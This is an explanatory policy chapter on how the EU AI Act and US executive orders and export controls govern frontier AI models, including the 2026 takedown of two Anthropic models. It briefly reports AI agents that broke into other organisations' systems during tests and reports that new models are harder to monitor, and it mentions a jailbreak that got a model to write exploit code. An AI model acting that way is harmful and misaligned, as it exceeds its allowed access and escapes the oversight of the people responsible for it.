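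## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to take a dangerous model off the market across 27 countries. It can also demand documents, test models itself and impose much larger fines than California or New York can. Those states can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, but they cannot take a dangerous model off the market.

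The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament pushed for some after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for these models, but negotiators agreed on binding duties in December. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024 (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*).

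The duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Leading developers replace their models every few months, so this grace period now matters little for frontier models.

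### One model from training to sale

Suppose an American company plans to sell access in Europe to the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier worked example, which needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video, so this model easily qualifies.

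The Act has stricter rules for models with systemic risk, meaning those with "high-impact capabilities" that could cause large-scale harm. *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The company can usually tell from its training plan whether it will cross the threshold, so the duty can arise before training begins. Officials then know that a large model is coming, but the company doesn't need their approval to train it.

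The company can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the stricter rules apply.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. This lets officials address capable models that needed little training compute. According to a European Commission FAQ, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. After six months, a company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation if it has new reasons.

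The number of models that pass the threshold is hard to establish. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but the Commission does not seem to have published one yet. Epoch AI counted 33 models, with another 22 possible, up to about mid-2025. The worldwide total must have grown since then, but some of those models were never on sale in Europe and others have left the market.

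Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model for the authorities and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip most of the documentation, unless the model has systemic risk.

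Because the example model does have systemic risk, the company has four more duties, which appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

- It must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use.
- It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, without undue delay.
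- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk is too much or which tests a model must pass. The details are in a separate code of practice.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Until the EU adopts a formal technical standard, companies that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act. Other companies have to show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

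Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the Act, because under Article 55 only a formal standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. Signing still helps in practice, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission has also said that it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

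The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. If the company in the example signed, it would have to adopt a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. It would then have to study at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

For each danger, the company defines in advance what level of risk it would accept. It then tests the model, normally with help from independent outside evaluators. It can test without them if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. If the risk is unacceptable, the company promises to stop developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced that risk.

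The company must also send the AI Office a report on the model, including test results and the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. Officials may therefore receive the evidence too late to prevent the release.

The promise closely resembles the one companies made in Seoul, but the Commission can now ask for the evidence and challenge a company's conclusion.

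The Code's incident-reporting rules cover more than those in California's SB 53. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Unlike SB 53, the Code requires signatories to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody has been hurt.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no major Chinese developer. The European Commission nevertheless says most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed.

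### From a request for information to a fine

National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but only the AI Office can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) points out. Its main powers, from mildest to most severe, are these:

1. It can require a company to hand over information, such as technical documentation and test results.
2. If that isn't enough, or if the Scientific Panel raises an alarm, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it, including through source code. It can appoint independent experts to do the work.
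3. It can require the company to correct a violation or reduce a serious systemic risk.
4. It can require the company to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
5. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is 30% of a year's revenue for a start-up with a turnover of €50 million.

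Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company can also be fined for ignoring a request, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a required measure. Christoph puts the maximum fine for ignored requests and refused access at 1% of turnover, but Article 101 sets it at 3%, the same as for the other violations.

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so Europe's fines are far more likely to affect a large developer's decisions. Even a €600 million fine might be tolerable for a company that spends billions on chips. Forced withdrawal from the European market would probably cost it more, so that is a stronger threat than the fine.

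Before the Commission fines a company, it must establish that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has consulted on detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

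Many cases may end in a settlement. If a company offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, which lets companies promise to change their behaviour without a formal finding that they broke the law.

The power to withdraw a model is a real but limited form of outside control. Companies do not need the AI Office's approval before putting a model on sale, so the office would normally act after release. A withdrawal would end sales in the EU without stopping the company from training the model or selling it elsewhere. It would also have little effect on copies of the model's weights that people had already downloaded.

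### What the AI Office has done so far

During the year before August 2026, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which companies provided information and discussed how to improve their risk management. It said it would continue to try these dialogues first and might use formal powers where they were not enough.

Within weeks, on August 24, the AI Office used those powers to send companies its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

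Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, chosen because they had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered its informal questions.

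When asked on September 11 about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has not publicly done any of these things.

In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on October 9 about loss of control, model monitoring and recursive self-improvement (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

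By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). There seems to be no public case so far in which the AI Office has evaluated a model under its new powers, required a company to change one or imposed a fine.

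The regulator has had only four months, which is little time to do more. The requests have already given officials a right to answers, which the American and British testing institutes lack, but the public can't see what the companies sent.

### The AI Omnibus and the Office's workload

The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, dates from July 8, 2026. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which concern particular uses of AI:

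| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. It also expected the wider package of changes to reduce costs for business. The Omnibus kept the duties for general-purpose models and the August 2026 date for enforcing them. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on December 2, 2026.

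The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, which would include a developer's own chatbot, and systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

The Office may not have enough people for this. In 2025 the Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125, but many of them work on research, innovation and other policy rather than enforcement. Christoph describes the unit that deals with systemic risk as small, though there seems to be no recent public figure for its size. He cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a think tank that favours strict enforcement, to have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. By comparison, Anthropic alone was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work in autumn 2026.

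The Scientific Panel adds 60 experts, including Yoshua Bengio, who can advise the AI Office and warn it about particular models. But most of them have jobs at universities or other organisations, so they can't replace permanent staff who read company reports, run evaluations and prepare cases that would withstand a court challenge.

### Does the Act cover training and internal use?

The Act's text is inconsistent about models that a company hasn't yet released. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A separate article excludes such activities from the Act's scope, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time.

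Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that, under these definitions taken together, the duties on evaluation, incidents and security may not apply to a model that a company is still testing and doesn't intend to release, however dangerous the model is. Constantin reports that lawyers have raised the same objection to the Commission's questions about the summer's incidents, which happened during tests.

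Other parts of the Act support a broader reading. Article 55 mentions risks that come from a model's development. The duty to notify the Commission can arise before training has finished, which would be odd if the Act did not apply during training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its main pre-training run and includes later versions that the same company builds from it. On that view, an unreleased version could come under the rules if it shares a pre-training run with a model already on sale in Europe.

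The Act may also cover models that a developer uses only internally. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can count as being on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A developer that let staff in Paris use an unreleased frontier model might therefore have to comply. However, the Act defines putting a system into service in terms of use in the EU, so a company that used the model only in California would have a good argument that the rule didn't apply.

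The Act is best read as requiring a company to deal with risks from training any model it later sells in Europe. It is much weaker for models that a company keeps for itself or releases only outside Europe. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The guidelines don't bind judges, so only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

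The Code partly fills this gap, because signatories promise not to continue developing or using a model whose risks they find unacceptable. But if a court decided that the Act did not apply to unreleased models, the Commission would have little power to enforce that promise for them. Even on the broadest reading of the Act, a company does not need the Commission's permission to begin a training run.

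### Too heavy or too weak?

Many companies consider the rules too burdensome. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act, including its rules for general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign the Code, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Defenders of the rules can reply that the heaviest duties fall on few companies. A business that only uses someone else's model has none of the duties in Article 55, and the leading developers already test for most of the same dangers under their own frameworks. Meta can also comply with the Act without using the Code. Kaplan's complaint has some force where the Code restricts model development before release, because the Act may not apply at that stage.

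Erben and colleagues recommend that the Commission raise the compute threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. The 200-billion-parameter model would then be exempt from the duties in Article 55 unless the Commission designated it. The change would reduce the burden on companies and let a small AI Office concentrate on the most capable models. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but it was still 10²⁵ FLOP in the text as amended in July 2026.

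Critics on the other side think the Commission relies too much on what companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, three groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) urged the Commission to use all its powers, up to fines and removing models from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They want the EU to be able to independently check companies' claims about training compute and test results.

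The Act already lets the AI Office do much of this by demanding access to a model, so the Office mainly lacks capacity. More than 30 companies had failed to publish a summary of their training data or to answer informal questions about copyright. The Office could fairly argue that dialogue can fix a problem faster than a formal case, but if dialogue didn't secure those fairly simple steps, it may not be enough when a company has to delay a valuable product.

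The critics also have reason to worry that enforcement will be slow. The Commission enforces the EU's Digital Services Act against large online platforms in a similar way. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first proceedings under that law within months but imposed no fines in the first year. It issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, two years after opening the case. At that pace, an investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic that began this winter would end in late 2028 or early 2029, when the models involved would probably be long out of date. The AI Act also gives people harmed by a model no right to compensation, and the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025.

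## US executive orders and federal control of model releases

The US has no statute that lets the government order a model off the market, so Presidents Biden and Trump have both relied on older laws and executive orders. In June 2026, the government forced two of Anthropic's models offline three days after their release, using export rules that long predate them. The European Commission has a statute that lets it order a model off the market but so far hasn't done so.

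### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its binding rules for frontier developers rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents broad authority over private industry for national defence. The order's full text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required the Commerce Department to demand reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by automating powerful cyberattacks. Models met this definition even if they had safeguards against such uses.

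Companies had to report on:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done about the dangers these revealed

Until Commerce wrote a more precise definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

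This duty applied earlier in development than most later American rules, because it covered training that a company had only planned. It gave officials information but no power to object to a training run or a release. The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to compel reports, though the government doesn't seem to have published what the companies filed. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was high for its time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, used less than half that many. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump took office.

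Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature, so rules made this way can end when a new president takes office.

### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration took a hands-off approach to frontier models until Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but has the government design a voluntary review for models that are good at hacking. A developer that takes part goes through these steps:

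1. It asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials. The decision depends on a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules that protect confidentiality and intellectual property.
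4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" together, and these partners get the model early.

Under the text, the 30 days end when the company releases the model to other trusted partners. Some summaries say they end at the public launch, which can come much later. If a company planned to give partners a model on October 1 and release it to the public on November 1, the government could have it from September 1, two months before the public.

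Partners can use the head start to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have a comparable tool. The order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to check vulnerabilities found this way and coordinate the patches.

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force on developers | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| What brings a model in | Training compute | Score on a classified hacking benchmark |
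| What the government gets | Reports | Access to the model |
| Dangers covered | Weapons, hacking, loss of control and others | Hacking |
| Power to refuse a release | None | None in the order itself |

The 2026 review covers fewer dangers than the 2023 reports. A model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The order also puts no conditions on training or internal use.

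The section on frontier models ends with a clause stating that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits only what officials may do under that section. A later section preserves the powers that other laws give to departments, including Commerce's power over exports, which the department used ten days later.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

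Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable was open to the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos had fewer, and only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing could use it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

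Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to notify a specific company that it needs an export licence for a named item. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement also covered the company's own foreign employees, so this was a rare case of a government restricting a frontier developer's internal use of its own model.

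The letter left Americans free to use both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic and the government seem to have disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, but the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites public reports of a bypass that unlocked the model's full hacking ability, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attack code.

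Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. This is the most specific public evidence on the question, but it comes from the company with the most to lose, and the government has not published its own assessment.

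Administration officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

Commerce eased the restrictions in stages. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, but the government had approved each organisation that would use it.

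Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and sends the request to an older model, so Fable now refuses harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, which Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, 19 days after switching it off, and kept working with the government on which other partners could use Mythos 5.

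Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for government research. Some of this was already under way, so it is hard to tell how much the ban added. But in the letter relaxing the rule for Mythos 5, Lutnick cited a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

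### Is access to a model an export?

Commerce has regularly sent is-informed letters to American chip and equipment makers, telling them they need a licence to supply particular customers in China. The letters are private and often come before a public rule. The Anthropic letter was broader than anything before it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

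Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Act's regulations let the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the concern about foreign intelligence services a factual basis. But a risk from a few countries does not obviously justify requiring a licence for a user in Canada.

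Both grounds also depend on Anthropic exporting something when a foreigner uses its model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether it does. Under the regulations, a company exports an item by sending it abroad. It also makes a "deemed export" if it releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Giving a foreigner a model's weights would probably qualify. But a customer only sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, without seeing the weights or source code.

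Commerce's past positions favour the narrower reading. In 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release. Its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

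The government's best argument may rest on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers copy its models' abilities this way. If people can extract a model's abilities by using it, giving them access starts to resemble transferring technology. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner ordinary finished software as a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

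Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another route, under which a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. But the letter named the two models rather than any particular kind of answer.

Commerce could have tried to add the models to its public list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025. Sanctions law would have been no easier to use, because it protects the flow of "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

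Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. Legion, which had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, argued in its June 23 complaint that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no court seems to have settled the question. The government's legal authority appears fairly strong over model weights but weak over ordinary use of a chatbot. But Anthropic risked heavy penalties if it ignored the letter, so the government could keep the model offline even with a doubtful legal theory.

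### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5. The company had planned an open launch. After it showed officials the model's capabilities and the release plans, they asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of vetted partners, and OpenAI gave the government the partners' names. Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

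No order seems to have compelled OpenAI to agree. The company called the limit a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a process for future releases. It also said that reviews of this kind were not sustainable, according to Axios. On July 8, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

OpenAI had just seen Commerce shut down Anthropic's best model, and it is impossible to know whether the company would have agreed otherwise. It also had its own reasons to cooperate, including a Defense Department contract and the hope of a more predictable process. Officials changed the launch of a major product by asking, without having to defend a legal theory.

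### The unpublished framework

Officials had 60 days from June 2 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

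Officials met large technology companies the next day. The review would exempt open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. The exemption may matter little while the best open models are some months behind the frontier. But a review before release would be more useful for open models than for closed ones, because a company can switch off a closed model but nobody can recall weights once they are released.

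Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. It sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government sent 132 pages of records within two weeks, but they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

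The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the remaining records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal. The government did provide an index of what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises:

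- a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cited as the record on its legal authority
- 28 emails and letters to AI developers, 46 pages in all, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model

The government cited national security and confidential business information among its reasons, and argued that the partners' names came from the developers' customer lists. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether these reasons are good enough.

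The dates of the emails and letters are among the best public evidence of how the review works. They run from June 25, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, to September 17, so officials were still clearing partners for early access about seven weeks after they finished the framework. But the index doesn't identify the models or the companies. OpenAI and others have since released more frontier models, including GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the public doesn't know which of them the NSA designated, how long the reviews took or whether officials asked for changes. There seems to be no public case of the government refusing a release under the framework.

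Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A strict ban would deny Britain's AISI access to them. But AISI has since published results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so any restriction is probably not absolute.

### Voluntary review or licensing in practice?

The administration says companies take part by choice. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the framework has "voluntary" in its title. Trump also prefers companies to regulate themselves. When he and industry leaders agreed to a separate voluntary accord on September 29, he told reporters that they would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The six companies that signed the accord have since agreed to hire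 outside auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has nonetheless created the equivalent of a licensing system, because officials set the standard a model must meet, help choose its first users and influence when the public gets it. The think tank concedes that none of these steps amounts to licensing on its own.

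Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, gave this view some support at a House hearing in July. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). If the official who can impose a ban links it to staying out of the programme, the programme is hardly voluntary in the usual sense.

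The arrangement still differs from an ordinary licence. A developer has no general duty to get permission before releasing a model, and the government has published no standard for passing the review. A licence also gives its holder some protection, because a regulator normally needs a reason to withdraw it and has to follow a procedure. Anthropic had no such protection when Commerce forced Fable offline three days after release, even though the company had let the government test the model's safeguards before launch.

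"Licensing in practice" fairly describes June and July 2026, when two leading developers could not offer their newest models to everyone until officials agreed. It is less certain that the phrase fits the months since. The reviews may have effectively become approvals, or they may be consultations that companies find useful, and the government is withholding the records that could settle this. Even if the critics are right, the system covers less than a full licensing law could. It checks closed models for hacking ability shortly before release and leaves developers free to decide what to train.

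### The security case for acting

Even critics accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a release. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and Anthropic itself wants a statute that lets the government block unsafe deployments.

Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. A jailbreak that fully unlocked the same abilities in Fable would have made them available to ordinary customers. Writing a new regulation usually takes months, but an attacker could use a jailbreak the day it became known. An is-informed letter let Commerce act within days, even though Fable was already released and testing beforehand had missed the problem. Some secrecy also makes sense, because publishing a jailbreak would help attackers, and publishing the hacking benchmark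 would let developers train models to do well or badly on it.

The case for this particular ban is weaker. If other public models could do what the Amazon researchers got Fable to do, the ban removed little danger. It also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to fix their systems. Axios reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

Kessler told the House committee that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and pointed to CAISI. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency ban, unless officials knew something they haven't disclosed. Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary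 export licence applications, but is-informed letters don't need their approval.

### Secrecy, favouritism and the courts

The government has good reason to classify a hacking benchmark, but its reason for keeping the review procedure secret is less clear. Developers can't prepare for a review without knowing the rules, which is a bigger problem for small companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview given to industry, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published.

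Some observers suspected in June that officials had singled Anthropic out with the export controls, because the company had already clashed with the administration. The Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk in February 2026, during a dispute over how the military could use its models. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that on August 28 a federal judge found the government's actions against Anthropic, including that designation, "illegal and baseless". The export controls were a separate matter.

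The evidence for retaliation in the export case is circumstantial. Two facts weigh against it: the government also restricted OpenAI's launch two weeks later, and it lifted the ban on Fable soon after Anthropic fixed the reported flaw. But OpenAI received a request and still had a limited launch, while Anthropic received a legal order that shut its models down completely. The difference may reflect timing, since Fable was already public and GPT-5.6 wasn't.

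Favouritism in early access to models would be hard for outsiders to detect because the names of the trusted partners are secret. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives its own party early access to a model before an election and denies it to the other party. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened.

Courts offer companies only limited protection. Order 14409 creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from the usual federal procedure for challenging agencies, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A company may also prefer to negotiate with the officials who will review its next model. Rulings can also come too late to help. The ruling on Anthropic's Pentagon designation came six months after the designation,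 and the export controls lasted less than three weeks.

Members of both parties criticised the government's approach at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that Commerce increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Several bills would create a statutory power to restrict models. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

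## Export controls on AI chips

The Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, years before it used the same export law to take two Anthropic models offline. It later extended the restrictions to other countries, including those under US arms embargoes. The controls are binding, and they apply earlier in AI development than almost any other rule for frontier AI, because a company without enough chips can't start a large training run.

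Whether a buyer gets an export licence depends on who will use the chips and where. Chinese developers can't legally buy the best chips, however carefully they test their models, so the controls help determine who can build frontier models. But the controls place no safety conditions on US developers, which can buy as many chips at home as they can afford.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

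The weights of the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example take up 400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, small enough to fit on a pocket-sized drive. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks from published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

Chips are a practical point of control because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of them, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips that American developers use, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. US rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology or equipment, so a chip can need an American licence even if it never passes through the United States.

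### Total processing performance

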